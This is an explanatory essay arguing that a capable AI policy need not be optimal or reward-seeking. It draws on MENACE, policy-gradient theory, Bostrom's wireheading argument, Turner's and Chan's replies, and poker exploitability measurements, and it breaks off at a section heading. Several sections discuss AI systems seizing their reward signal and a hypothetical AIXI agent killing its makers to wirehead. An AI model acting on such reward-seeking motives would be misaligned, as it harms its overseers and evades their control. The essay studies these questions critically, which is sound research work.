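# Mistaking a highly capable AI policy for a fully optimized one

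## The inference and the terms needed to judge it

Much writing on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) tries to predict what future systems will want. Nobody can examine those systems yet, so writers often reason from training instead. Developers train many AI systems by scoring their behaviour and adjusting them so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Some writers argue that a system that cared only about its score would take every chance to raise it, including by cheating, and that no rival could outscore it. They argue that present systems do not behave this way because training has not taken them far enough. On this view, each gain in capability takes them further, so a sufficiently capable system will want the score.

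Set out line by line, with "reward" for the score that training assigns:

1. Training pushes a system toward the behaviour that earns the most reward possible.
2. A more capable system is one that training has pushed further.
3. So a more capable system is closer to that best possible behaviour.
4. A system with the best possible behaviour would pursue reward.
5. So sufficiently capable systems will pursue reward.

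The last line is a conclusion about motives, so it also depends on an assumption that the list leaves out. A system may come close to the best possible score without having motives like those of the best possible system.

The inference from "capable" to "best possible" appears in careful recent work. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent with a fixed objective about outcomes will bring about a catastrophe. The agent in its model has full knowledge of its environment and exactly maximizes an imperfect stand-in for its designer's wishes, and the paper describes this as "the policy of a very capable agent". The theorem holds for this agent, which is at the maximum by definition. Whether it holds for a given product depends on how close that product comes to the maximum. The difference matters because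 the paper also proves that an agent with suitably limited capabilities would do valuable work.

### Policy, reward and the optimality gap

A machine made of matchboxes shows the parts of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes MENACE, a device that learned to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) as the player who moves first. It had one matchbox for each of the 287 essentially different positions that player can face, and each box held beads in a different colour for each available move. To choose a move, an operator shook and tilted the box for the current position, and the first bead to reach the front decided the move. After the game, the operator adjusted the three or four boxes that had been used. If MENACE had lost, the operator removed the bead that had decided the move from each box.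 After a draw, the operator added one extra bead of the same colour to each box, and after a win, three.

A *policy* is the rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. MENACE's policy is the whole set of boxes with their current contents, because the contents determine how likely each move is in each position. In a modern system the policy is usually a neural network. A language model, for instance, assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. *Reward* is the number the training process assigns to behaviour. MENACE's reward is 3 for a win, 1 for a draw and −1 for a defeat.

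A single game says little about a policy that draws its moves at random, so researchers look at the average. In OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of the AI company's tutorial for beginners, the formula is

J(π) = E[R(τ)], with τ drawn from π

Here π is the policy, τ is one attempt at a task from start to finish, R(τ) is the total reward collected in that attempt, and E means the average over the attempts that π would produce. J(π) is the policy's *return* (textbooks often say "expected return"). For language models, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, use a version with a single reward for each complete response:

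J(π) = E[r(x, y)], with x drawn from μ and y drawn from π(· | x)

The letter μ stands for the distribution of prompts, x for one prompt, y for the response, and r(x, y) for the reward that the response earns. An *optimal policy* is one whose return is as high as any policy's can be. That highest value is J*, and the *optimality gap* is what a policy lacks:

J* = max J(π) over all allowed policies π

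optimality gap = J* − J(π)

If MENACE plays noughts and crosses only against an opponent who never makes a mistake, it can't win, so the best possible result is a draw every time and J* is 1. If it draws nine games in ten and loses the tenth, its return is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its gap is 0.2. If the opponent instead moves at random, almost every game becomes winnable and J* rises to nearly 3. A policy that draws every game, which was optimal against the perfect opponent, now has a gap of almost 2. If the reward for a draw were raised to 3, the same as for a win, that policy would be optimal again.

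A policy is therefore optimal only relative to a reward, a distribution of tasks and a set of allowed policies. Huang and colleagues take J* over every conceivable mapping from prompts to responses, but training searches only the policies that one network architecture can represent, so some of the gap may be impossible to close by training that network. Writers also idealize unlimited training in different ways, for example as an endless run of the actual algorithm or as the best policy that a network of a given size could hold, and the resulting policies need not have the same motives.

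### What a training step does

The basic method for training a policy on reward is the policy-gradient update, and its oldest form, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. The system produces some responses. For each one, the training program works out which small change to the network's adjustable numbers, θ, would make that response more likely, and it makes the change in proportion to the reward:

new θ = θ + α · r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

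The last factor is the direction that makes response y more likely, and α sets the size of the step. MENACE's bead rule is similar to this update but cruder. Michie later refined the rule by judging each result against the average of past results, so that a draw counted as a success after a run of defeats. Modern methods commonly measure reward against an average too.

The update acts only on behaviour the system has produced. Huang and colleagues point out that when reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the network learns nothing from a batch without a correct answer. MENACE had a more severe form of this limitation. Its boxes for the last stage of the game started with one bead of each colour, so a single defeat permanently removed a move from such a box.

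The procedure doesn't use the optimal policy, and training can settle on a policy far from it. Michie simulated the machine on a computer as it learned against an opponent who moved at random, and neither of two runs reached infallible play. He attributed this to overly strong reinforcements, which made the machine develop preferences too early and never entirely unlearn them.

Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE can raise a policy's reward while making the best response less likely. Their case has one prompt and a starting model that gives the best response at least one time in six, and they calculate every update exactly, which rules out bad luck in sampling. In the first phase of training, reward rises steadily and the optimality gap shrinks, but the probability of the best response falls until it is exponentially small, because the gains come from responses that are decent but not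 the best. Progress then stalls, and the policy needs an exponentially long time to recover. The case is artificial, though Huang and colleagues expect the effect to persist in real training. They also prove that some methods avoid it by repeatedly re-anchoring the policy to its own latest version.

So the premise that training pushes toward the optimum is fair as a claim about the direction in which a training step moves reward. It does not establish how far the policy still is from the optimum, and a policy can get closer to the optimal reward without getting closer to the optimal behaviour.

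### Capability is a separate quantity

*Capability* is how well a system performs across a wide range of tasks, measured apart from its training reward. Testers can measure it with exams, programming tasks or games without knowing what reward the developers used. The optimality gap, by contrast, is always relative to a particular reward and set of tasks.

A system can also excel in only one domain. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) note that programs for playing chess and predicting protein structures outperform people in their domains, and can outperform generalist AI systems there too. They judge such programs unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control. High skill in one domain is thus weak evidence of capability in the wide sense.

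Neither quantity fixes the other, as everyday cases show.

| | Optimal for the named reward | Short of optimal for the named reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Widely capable** | An adult who knows noughts and crosses well, scored on never losing | A chess grandmaster, scored on never spoiling a won or drawn game |
| **Hardly capable of anything else** | A lookup table for noughts and crosses, scored on never losing | MENACE after its first few games, scored on never losing |

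The lookup table lists a sound move for every position in noughts and crosses. Nobody can play the game better, but the table can do nothing else. The adult plays just as well and can also drive a car. Both have a gap of zero, though the adult is far more capable.

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) measured mistakes in chess using tablebases, which are computer-made tables of the result under best play for every position with up to a given number of pieces. The tablebases used in the paper covered six pieces. They allow perfect play by lookup within that limit and are useless beyond it. The paper examined 880,000 positions with at most six pieces from tournament games between the strongest players in the world, leaving out those where the player to move was already lost. It counted as a blunder any move that threw away a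 win or a draw.

Stronger players blundered less often, but they still blundered. A simple model best fitted the tournament data when it made a sound move about 100 times as likely as a blunder, compared with about 15 times for amateurs playing online. The position mattered more than the player's skill. Players rated 2700, who are among the best alive, blundered more often in positions where nine in ten legal moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did in positions where three in ten were. In a few positions that came up thousands of times online, stronger amateurs erred more often than weaker ones, so the more skilled players were further from optimal play.

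The two quantities can rise together even though neither determines the other. More training on a reward may well improve both a system's general skill and its return. But someone has to show that this happened in the case at hand, and anyone who starts from the premise that a more capable system is one that training has pushed further is assuming it. The assumption looks doubtful for language models, since developers begin reinforcement learning with a model that is already capable.

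### "Optimized for", "optimal for" and "optimizing for"

Three phrases that sound almost alike do much of the damage in this argument. MENACE can carry all of them.

MENACE was *optimized for* good results. The phrase refers to its history, in which Michie's rule for adding and removing beads changed the boxes to raise the machine's score.

A machine is *optimal for* good results only if no allowed policy would score higher against the same opponents. Michie's simulated versions failed this test against an opponent who moved at random. A machine could pass it without any training if somebody filled the boxes with the right beads by hand.

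A machine is *optimizing for* good results if it chooses its moves in order to bring them about. MENACE doesn't do this, because its move is determined by which bead rolls to the front of a box, and no part of it represents a win or compares moves by where they would lead. Even if its beads produced perfect play, it still wouldn't be optimizing for anything. Training doesn't need to produce anything more sophisticated here because, according to *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly.

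*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the distinction its usual form in AI safety. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible actions or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Performance alone therefore cannot show whether a system is an optimizer, because that depends on what happens inside it.

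Even if a system pursues a goal, that goal may differ from what its training rewarded. *Utility ≠ Reward* (Mikulik, 2019) uses humans as an example. Evolution selected people for replication, and many human goals, such as starting a family, resemble it. But if people cared about replication itself, they would donate eggs and sperm far more often than they do. Evolution is only an analogy for machine training, but the example shows that a system optimized for X may not itself be optimizing for X.

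Ordinary talk about reinforcement learning hides the difference. OpenAI's tutorial notes that people often use "policy" and "agent" interchangeably, as in "The policy is trying to maximize reward." That sentence is harmless as shorthand for the problem that the training program is solving, but as a description of the trained policy it asserts a strong motive. A policy with that motive is a *reward-seeker*, meaning that it prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) framed this test for what it calls a "reward optimizer". A reward-seeking MENACE, if one were possible, would prefer having someone add beads to its boxes to winning a game.

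A reader who has to judge an argument of this kind can put it through the following checks, in order:

1. Find the sentence where the argument passes from "capable" to "optimal".
2. Measure, or at least estimate, how far the system's policy is from the optimum for the reward in question.
3. Trace where the system's gains in capability came from, and how much of them came from training on that reward.
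4. Ask whether a near-optimal score would settle the motive, or whether policies with quite different motives could earn it.
5. Weigh the ways in which the argument could still be right, because greater capability really does narrow the gap.
6. Compare the prediction with what successive AI models have done.
7. Decide whether reasoning from the optimum is sound for the purpose at hand.

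## Finding the step from "capable" to "optimal" in an argument

In many arguments about AI motives, an early paragraph describes a skilled system and a later one describes what would be best for a system with a certain goal. The reader then assumes that the capable system is optimal, though few arguments make that step explicit. Rewriting the argument as a list of premises makes the step visible.

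In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace found that a key term, "goal-directed", may change meaning partway through a broad argument for AI risk. Economic pressure and training may both favour goal-directed systems. But the danger comes from systems with a zealous drive to control everything, and Grace doubts that either favours goal-directedness in that sense. A company that wants an AI to finish projects may need something much weaker.

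"Capable" can turn into "optimal" in the same way. To catch it:

1. Write the conclusion first, with the system and the motive named: "an AI trained like this will prefer A to B".
2. Write the fewest premises that lead to it, in the author's own words where possible.
3. Beside each premise, note what it is about: a real trained system, the training procedure, or an ideal agent that maximizes something by definition.
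4. Replace loose words with exact ones. "Capable" becomes a claim about performance on named tasks. "Optimal" becomes a claim that no allowed policy earns a higher return.
5. Find the line where the subject changes from the trained system to the ideal agent, and write the sentence that would justify the change, such as "any system this skilled has an optimality gap too small to matter". Then delete that sentence and see whether the conclusion still follows.

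If the conclusion still follows without the assumption that the policy is optimal, the argument doesn't depend on optimality, and a reader should judge it on other grounds. Otherwise, the assumption needs evidence, which the author may not have offered because they never wrote the assumption down. Sometimes the reader adds the assumption, for instance by applying Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's theorem about an ideal agent to a real product.

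### Wordings to look for

Certain phrases often appear where an argument moves from a capable policy to an optimal one. Each has a harmless reading and another that assumes what the author has to show.

| Wording | Harmless reading | Reading that assumes optimality |
|---|---|---|
| "sufficiently advanced", "smart enough" | able to do some stated thing | at or near the best possible score on its training reward |
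| "in the limit" | what a stated algorithm approaches with endless data, under stated conditions | what a very capable real system will be like |
| "really smart agents will" | agents that already have the goal will pursue it well | intelligence brings the goal with it |
| "the agent tries to maximize reward" | the training program is solving a maximization problem | the trained system wants reward |
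| "converged" | further training barely changes the behaviour | the behaviour is the best there is |
| "highly optimized" | training has changed the system a great deal | little reward is left to gain |

"Sufficiently" needs particular care, because an author who gives no threshold can dismiss any counterexample, for instance by saying that a skilled system with no interest in its reward was not yet sufficiently advanced. A reader can ask what the system would have to be able to do, and how an outside observer could tell that it could do it. "Highly optimized" is less of a problem when the author defends it openly, as Eliezer Yudkowsky does with his thesis that powerful agents will be highly optimized.

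### Bostrom's reinforcement learner

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an influential version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). In chapter 12 he surveys ways of giving an AI the values its makers intend, and considers reinforcement learning as one of them. His worry is *wireheading*, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was supposed to encourage. Written out as premises, the passage runs roughly like this:

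1. A reinforcement learner often builds an evaluation function, which assigns values to situations, actions or whole policies.
2. With experience, its estimates of those values become more accurate.
3. It learns only about means. So far as it has a final goal, the goal stays the same, which is to maximize future reward.
4. Reward is a special kind of input that the system receives from its environment.
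5. A system with a sophisticated enough model of the world will see that it can produce this input directly.
6. So wireheading is a likely outcome for any such system.

The conclusion depends on the premise that the system's final goal is always reward. Without that premise, a system with a better world model may know how to wirehead and still be indifferent to doing so, because knowing that it could seize the reward signal gives it no reason to. Bostrom hedged the premise with "insofar as" because he wasn't asserting that every reinforcement learner has a final goal. But he left the hedge out of the conclusion, which covers any reinforcement agent with the right sort of world model.

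The step from skill to optimality is in the premise that the system's estimates become increasingly accurate. Bostrom's example of an evaluation function is a program that learns backgammon by improving its estimates of board positions. Such a program gets better at judging positions like the ones it meets. To choose wireheading because of its estimates, a system would need an accurate estimate for something it has never done, in a kind of situation its training never included. Growing accuracy on familiar tasks doesn't show that it would have one. Earlier in the chapter, Bostrom states the general idea with suitable caution. He treats maximizing expected utility as an ideal that designers could build an agent to approximate, and adds that "the approximation might get closer as the agent gets more intelligent".

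It matters which algorithms Bostrom had in mind. In methods that learn an evaluation function, the program typically compares the available actions and takes the one with the highest estimated future reward, so "its goal is reward" is at least a fair first description of what the code does. REINFORCE has no evaluation function, and the policy it produces need not estimate reward at all.

A summary can easily lose the distinction between a capable policy and an optimal one. *Superintelligence 20* (2015), an online reading group's guide to the chapter, says that in reinforcement learning a machine receives a reward signal and "tries to maximize" it. One participant in the discussion asked why anyone should assume that an AI would be so much better described as a utility maximizer than people are. Bostrom thinks people fit that description poorly, and that this is partly why they don't try to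 shut down the process through which they acquire new values.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner challenges the premise about a constant goal by asking what a training update strengthens. When someone goes out for pizza with friends, the taste releases reward in the brain, which makes the thoughts and choices that led there more likely. Those thoughts were probably that the shop is nearby or that it will be fun to see everyone. If the person wasn't thinking about reward, there was no reward-directed thought to strengthen. Turner allows that someone who did go out thinking "this will be so rewarding" would become a little more of a reward-seeker.

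Turner then imagines an AI that people train to put rubbish in a bin. They train it by pressing a button that triggers an update. The AI correctly works out that if it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again. Turner sees no reason why it would want that, since all its reinforced tendencies concern rubbish.

A defender of Bostrom's premise can point to mathematics. For some reinforcement-learning algorithms there are convergence theorems, which prove that the algorithm reaches an optimal policy. If training must end at the optimum, and the optimum includes wireheading, the motive hardly matters. Turner answers with one of the simplest such algorithms, *value iteration*. It keeps a table with a value V for every situation s, and repeatedly applies this rule to all of them:

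V(s) ← max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · V(s′) ]

Here a is an action, r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking it, s′ is the situation it leads to, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When the values stop changing, the policy takes the action that gives the highest value inside the brackets.

In Turner's example, a hugely rewarding drug is on the other side of the world. Suppose the drug gives a reward of 1,000 and is fifty moves from home, staying at home gives 1 per move, and γ is 0.95. The first round of updates gives the position one move from the drug a value of 1,000. The second gives the position two moves away a value of 950, and each later round extends the value one move closer to home. After 49 rounds it still hasn't reached home, where staying is worth at most 20. On the fiftieth round, setting out becomes worth about 81, and the policy switches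 to going for the drug.

Turner observes that if people's learning came with this guarantee, it would force them to become drug addicts. It doesn't force them to because the theorem's conditions don't hold. Value iteration starts with a complete model of the situations and what each action does in them. An algorithm without that model has to learn by acting, and the usual guarantees then require it to keep trying every action in every situation. Turner notes that an AI that tried every action even once would soon kill itself, so general-purpose systems in the real world won't explore that way. They won't explore wireheading either, and he concludes that the theorems don't apply to them "even in spirit".

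This removes one support for Bostrom's conclusion but doesn't prove the opposite. Turner himself says that a system that happened to hit the reward button early in training would become more likely to hit it again, and he advises keeping the button away from the system until it can foresee the effects of hitting it. What the system tried in training therefore matters a great deal. He also expects intelligent reinforcement learners to care somewhat about reward, but only as a weaker secondary motive, because he thinks they will first come to pursue something that went along with reward in training.

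Turner separately discusses AIXI, a theoretical, uncomputable agent that maximizes expected reward by definition. He agrees that it would kill its makers and then wirehead forever, unless they gave it something like a constant reward. He dismisses the example as irrelevant in practice because, as far as he knows, no real system trained by reinforcement learning approaches AIXI in the limit. Under the rewriting procedure, AIXI is an ideal agent, so an argument that starts with it still needs the sentence connecting it to a trained system.

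In a note added in September 2023, Turner restricts the essay to *model-free* policy-gradient methods, including REINFORCE and its widely used descendant PPO (proximal policy optimization). These methods adjust how likely the system is to take particular actions, without building a model of its surroundings to plan with. Turner had already acknowledged in the original essay that he had not analysed what happens when developers train a language model on text and then apply reinforcement learning to it, a gap that now looks large.

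### How "optimized for" became "optimal for"

Turner returned to Bostrom in a 2024 essay on his website, TurnTrout. He quoted Bostrom's claim, from the chapter's summary, that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that "seeks to maximize a reward signal", and called it "nonsense". He wrote that in the most useful modern methods, reward is a tool for controlling the strength of updates to the network. He guessed that control theorists of the 1950s spoke of minimizing cost, which was reasonable for their own problems, that reinforcement-learning researchers adapted this into maximizing reward, and that Bostrom repeated them.

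Lawrence Chan, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with part of this in a comment that year but located the mistake elsewhere. Chan pointed out that researchers around Turner had known for years that a policy gradient makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so the mistake couldn't come from ignorance of the algorithm. Chan thought people had confused "this policy is optimized for X" with "this policy is optimal for X", and Bostrom's passage is an example. Bostrom is right about the optimum, since an agent that wireheads does collect more reward than one that behaves as it did in training. The mistake is to assume that whatever an optimization process produces is the best solution to the problem. Chan distinguished this from the mistake of assuming that a policy selects its actions by the score that training used to select the policy.

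Turner doubted that knowing the formula had protected anyone. He compared researchers who knew it to an economist with a doctorate who can do the algebra of expected value without believing it, and so buys a lottery ticket every week. Turner and Chan could each be right about different people. Chan's diagnosis is more useful for judging an argument, because the difference between "optimized for" and "optimal for" applies to any training algorithm.

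Chan also explained why able people made the jump, and most of the reasons were respectable. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did early theoretical work on AI risk, studied idealized agents because they thought anyone who couldn't reason about an optimal agent would be badly confused about a real one. Optimal agents are also often easier to analyse than policies that fall short of the optimum. These are good reasons to study optimal agents, but they aren't evidence that real systems resemble them. Chan thought many researchers had slid from conclusions about the optimal agents they studied to conclusions about the real systems they cared about.

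Another reason was that AI systems were weak at the time, so an ideal agent could seem a better model of a powerful future system than any existing system was. Chan thinks this view has become increasingly hard to defend since OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019.

The methods popular at the time also mattered. Among the most celebrated results of the mid-2010s were DQN, which learned to play Atari games by estimating the future reward of each action, and AlphaGo, which searched through possible moves in the board game Go. Both include a component that looks for the action with the highest estimated value, so researchers who expected advanced AI to grow out of such programs had some reason to picture it as an explicit maximizer. Chan thinks this picture turned out to be wrong for the leading language models, whose developers mostly use variants of the policy gradient. Chan also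 mentions how the field's pioneers described their algorithms, and that the phrases sound alike.

The comment ends by warning against the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that a policy gradient can never produce an intelligent system that pursues goals because it "just" makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Chan thinks many academics in machine learning made this mistake, and likens it to believing that a model trained to predict the next word can only ever be a statistical parrot. A simple training rule does not limit what the trained network does internally in this way.

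### Systems that plan

The main objection to Turner's reply is that it applies to the wrong kind of system. A *model-based* system uses a model of how its surroundings respond to predict the consequences of an action before acting. The opening question of *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of Turner's essay, cites the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who had argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

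The point about exploration is much weaker for systems that plan. A system without a model has to stumble on the drug before it can learn to seek it, but a planner with a good model can foresee the reward of something it has never tried, much as people know about drugs they have never taken. Bostrom's passage describes such a planner, with a world model good enough for it to find the shortcut.

One participant in the discussion argues that AlphaGo optimizes for reward. In each simulated game, it picks the move with the highest sum of the average result its search has found for that move so far and a bonus for moves it has examined less. The results come partly from a trained network's prediction of who will win and partly from playing simulated games to the end, where a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1.

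Turner argues that even AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, does not care about the reward signal itself, because it searches with a learned evaluator that may track something merely associated with reward, such as winning or capturing pieces. He would concede the point if most of the program's strength came from searching on the reward signal directly. One reply is that search corrects the evaluator, since a search that covered the whole game would judge moves only by their true results. This is true of unlimited search, but no Go program has it. Even unlimited search would not lead to wireheading in Go, because the program's model contains only legal moves, so seizing the scoring mechanism is not among the options it compares.

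The discussion also contains a more damaging objection, because it applies to the model-free methods to which Turner had narrowed his claim. A policy gradient can train a network that is itself a learner. Consider a task in which a network chooses repeatedly between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. A plain network with no input learns to pull left. If the experimenter stops training and swaps the levers, it keeps pulling left, and when training resumes it unlearns the habit slowly. The same method can also train a network that has a memory and receives the history of its rewards, using levers that sometimes swap. Even after training has stopped and its weights are fixed, this network responds to a swap by pulling the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then changing over. The training rule had no model of the levers, but the network behaves as if it had one and uses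 it to get reward.

The case refutes any claim that model-free training can't produce a policy that pursues reward. It doesn't show that the network is a reward-seeker in the sense of Turner's test, since the task consists entirely of pulling the rewarded lever, and there is no other way to get the reward. Good performance doesn't reveal the mechanism either. The same contributor notes that, once the problem is solved, the network could be replaced by a one-line rule that repeats the last choice if past rewards add up to more than five and otherwise switches. The contributor thinks the outcome generally depends on the system, its environment, the amount of computation and data, and how far training has converged. On that view, knowing which algorithm was used and how capable the policy is isn't enough to determine its motive.

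Others in the discussion went further. One wrote that "for a smart enough RL system, reward is the optimization target". A contributor who had researched the role of dopamine in human decisions gave the fullest defence of this view, arguing that people do optimize for reward, but badly. On this account, most people say they would refuse a machine that gave them a lifetime of simulated pleasure because they picture abandoning their families so vividly that it outweighs the many pleasures they would gain. The contributor concluded that more rational and capable people, and well-designed AI planners, should pursue future reward more strictly.

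Once rewritten, this argument depends on how the system chooses. If a system picks whichever action has the highest estimated reward, better estimates bring its choices closer to the reward-maximizing ones. If it picks actions for some other reason, better estimates make it better at that other thing. The dopamine researcher comes close to conceding this by limiting the claim to agents that choose by the highest estimated sum of future rewards and estimate it fairly accurately. So the objection saves Bostrom's conclusion for planners that choose by reward and whose world model includes the source of that reward, but it gives no reason to think that becoming more capable will make a system choose that way.

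Language models don't fit neatly into either the model-free or the model-based category. Their reinforcement learning is mostly model-free, but one participant in *When is reward ever the optimization target* holds that ordinary training already makes them model-based. Another expects developers to turn them into agents with explicit goals, whatever effect the training method had. This second participant finds the term "model-based" too unclear outside classic reinforcement learning to settle the question, and suggests asking directly which properties of a model would lead it to optimize for reward.

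## Measuring how far a policy is from its optimum

Treating a skilled system as optimal requires evidence that its optimality gap is small. For most AI systems, nobody can compute this gap because nobody knows the best possible return. For some games, however, researchers have worked out optimal or very nearly optimal play and can check how close strong programs come to it. Poker has the best record of such measurements, because a group at the University of Alberta built a series of strong programs over more than a decade and later measured nearly all of them.

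### Exploitability in limit hold'em

Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player form of poker. Each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages. The players bet fixed amounts between stages, with a limit on the number of raises. Before seeing any cards, one player must put in a small bet and the other a bet twice as large, called the big blind. Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per game, written mb/g. If the big blind is $10, a player who wins 50 mb/g makes 50 cents a game on average. Professionals use 50 mb/g as a rule of thumb for what a strong player should aim to win.

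As with MENACE, a poker program's return depends on its opponent. *Exploitability* uses the opponent best suited to beat the program:

exploitability(π) = v − min u(π, ω) over all opponents ω

Here u(π, ω) is the average amount that policy π wins from opponent ω, and v is the average that an optimal player can guarantee against anybody. The dealer has an advantage in hold'em, so the players take turns as dealer, which makes v zero. Exploitability is then the amount per game that π would lose to its worst possible opponent, known as its *best response*. If J(π) is the average result of π against its best response, the optimal value J* is 0 and exploitability equals the optimality gap.

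Once the program's strategy is fixed, finding the best response to it is an ordinary planning problem. The opponent works backwards from the end of the game and, at each decision, chooses the action that does best against the hands the program is likely to hold. But limit hold'em is so large that a computer examining three billion states a second would need ten years to go through it once. In 2011 Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, found ways to share work between states that a player can't tell apart, which cut the job to 76 days on one processor, or about a day on 72.

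A poker policy that ignores its cards and always folds loses its forced bet every game. That bet is a whole big blind in half the games and half a big blind in the rest, so the policy is exploitable for 750 mb/g (thousandths of a big blind per game). This makes it less exploitable than a policy that always calls, at 1,163 mb/g, or one that always raises, at 3,698 mb/g.

A policy's exploitability can be very different from its loss to an optimal opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the optimal strategy is to choose each option at random with equal probability. A player who always chooses rock is as exploitable as possible, losing every game to an opponent who always chooses paper. Yet the same player breaks even on average against the optimal strategy, because optimal play in this sense protects against losing on average but isn't designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes.

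### Programs that beat professionals

Limit hold'em has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ points at which a player must make a decision, too many for the methods of the 2000s. Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, describes the usual workaround, in which researchers build a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical, solve it, and translate the solution back into the real game. From 2007 the Alberta group solved its simplified games with *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR). In CFR, two strategies play each other repeatedly. After each round, the algorithm calculates how much better each possible action would have done at each decision, and makes the actions that would have done better more likely. The average strategy over all the rounds approaches optimal play in whatever game the algorithm is running on.

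In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) computed the exploitability of each of their group's programs and played each one against Cepheus, a nearly optimal program the group had finished in 2014. The group entered programs named Hyperborean in an annual computer competition and built Polaris for matches against people.

| Program | Year | Exploitability (mb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mb/g) |
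|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 2003 | too slow to compute | 74.9 |
| Hyperborean 2007 | 2007 | 298 | 27.4 |
| Polaris 2007 | 2007 | 276 | 26.2 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 2008 | 267 | 22.5 |
| Polaris 2008 | 2008 | 235 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 2010 | 135 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR | 2012 | 37 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus | 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

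Polaris narrowly lost a match against professionals in 2007 and narrowly won another in 2008. According to Johanson, this was the first time a computer beat professionals in a meaningful poker match. The winning program was still exploitable for 235 mb/g. Always folding is exploitable for 750 mb/g, so by this measure Polaris was only about two-thirds of the way from always folding to perfect play.

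The professionals couldn't win those 235 mb/g because they didn't know Polaris's strategy. Johanson and colleagues doubt that any opponent could win the full amount, even against a less exploitable program, without knowing the program's complete strategy in advance. Cepheus, which plays almost optimally but doesn't adapt to its opponent, won only 22 mb/g from Polaris.

Polaris had at least two optimality gaps. It fell 235 mb/g short of the optimum against its best response. Against Cepheus, nobody can win more than 0.986 mb/g on average, so Polaris's loss of 22 mb/g put it about 23 mb/g short. Someone who calls a program "near-optimal" without naming the opponents can use a small gap against one opponent as evidence for a claim that requires a small gap against a best response.

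The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than Hyperborean 2008 did (18.9 versus 22.5), but its exploitability was higher (441 versus 267). The 2009 program used strategy grafting, which solves a simplified game in separate fragments. This allowed a much more detailed simplification, which improved the program's play, but solving in fragments gives no guarantee about the worst case. Anyone who judged the two programs by their match results would have thought the newer one was closer to optimal.

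That was the one clear exception. Bowling and colleagues report that every other generation improved on both measures. In the table, CFR-BR lost slightly more to Cepheus than Hyperborean 2011 did, but the difference is well within the margin of error. This gives some support to the idea that skill and closeness to the optimum rise together, as they mostly did over seven years of steady progress by one group.

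Johanson and colleagues computed the exploitability of seven programs by various authors that entered the 2010 competition. The top-ranked program was exploitable for 300 mb/g. Two versions of Hyperborean were practically level with it in play, losing to it by only 3 and 1 mb/g, but were exploitable for only 135 and 141 mb/g. Another entrant, PULPO, was among the most exploitable, at 399 mb/g, but won the event that rewarded taking the most money from the whole field. It was deliberately designed to accept more exploitability in return for higher winnings against weak players.

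Matches are also a noisy way to compare good programs. Bowling and colleagues calculate that an ordinary match of 100,000 games has a margin of error of 31 mb/g, which is more than Cepheus won from any program in the table except PsOpti4. So they had most of the programs play two million games each and dealt every set of cards twice, with the players' positions swapped, to cancel out most of the luck.

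### When more training widens the gap

A second result from the simplified games bears more directly on claims about training. Johanson and colleagues ran CFR for billions of rounds on two simplified games of equal size and tracked the exploitability of the resulting strategies along the way. Exploitability in the simplified game keeps falling, as the mathematics of CFR guarantees, but in real hold'em it dropped quickly at first and then rose slowly and steadily. The researchers call this a form of overfitting, in which a strategy keeps improving at the task it trains on while getting worse at the one it is meant for.

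A convergence theorem held throughout, but it applied to the simplified game. Past a certain point, each further round of training took the program closer to that game's optimum and further from the full game's. Anyone who claims that more training brings a policy closer to "the optimum" therefore has to specify which task's optimum they mean, and whether the policy was trained on that task or a substitute.

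CFR-BR used the same simplified game as Hyperborean 2011, but its algorithm searched the strategies that game allowed for the one least exploitable in the real game. The result was exploitable for 37 mb/g, against 106 for Hyperborean. At least 69 mb/g of Hyperborean's exploitability therefore came from its training objective and could be removed without a larger program. However, CFR-BR did no better than Hyperborean against Cepheus, so a developer who looked only at match results would have had no reason to prefer it.

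An unexpected result from Polaris supports the same conclusion. The 2008 version was a team of five strategies with colour names. Pink was an ordinary solution to its simplified game, and the 235 in the table is Pink's figure. The group trained Orange on altered payoffs, in which every win counted for 7 per cent more than it was worth, because poker players believe that aggressive play does better against weak opponents. Everybody expected this to make Orange more exploitable in the worst case. Measured on the true payoffs, Orange was exploitable for 227 mb/g, slightly less than Pink, so training on the wrong reward had produced a policy closer to the optimum for the right one. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the altered payoffs may have hidden some of the errors that came from simplifying the game.

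### Cepheus, a near-optimal program with one skill

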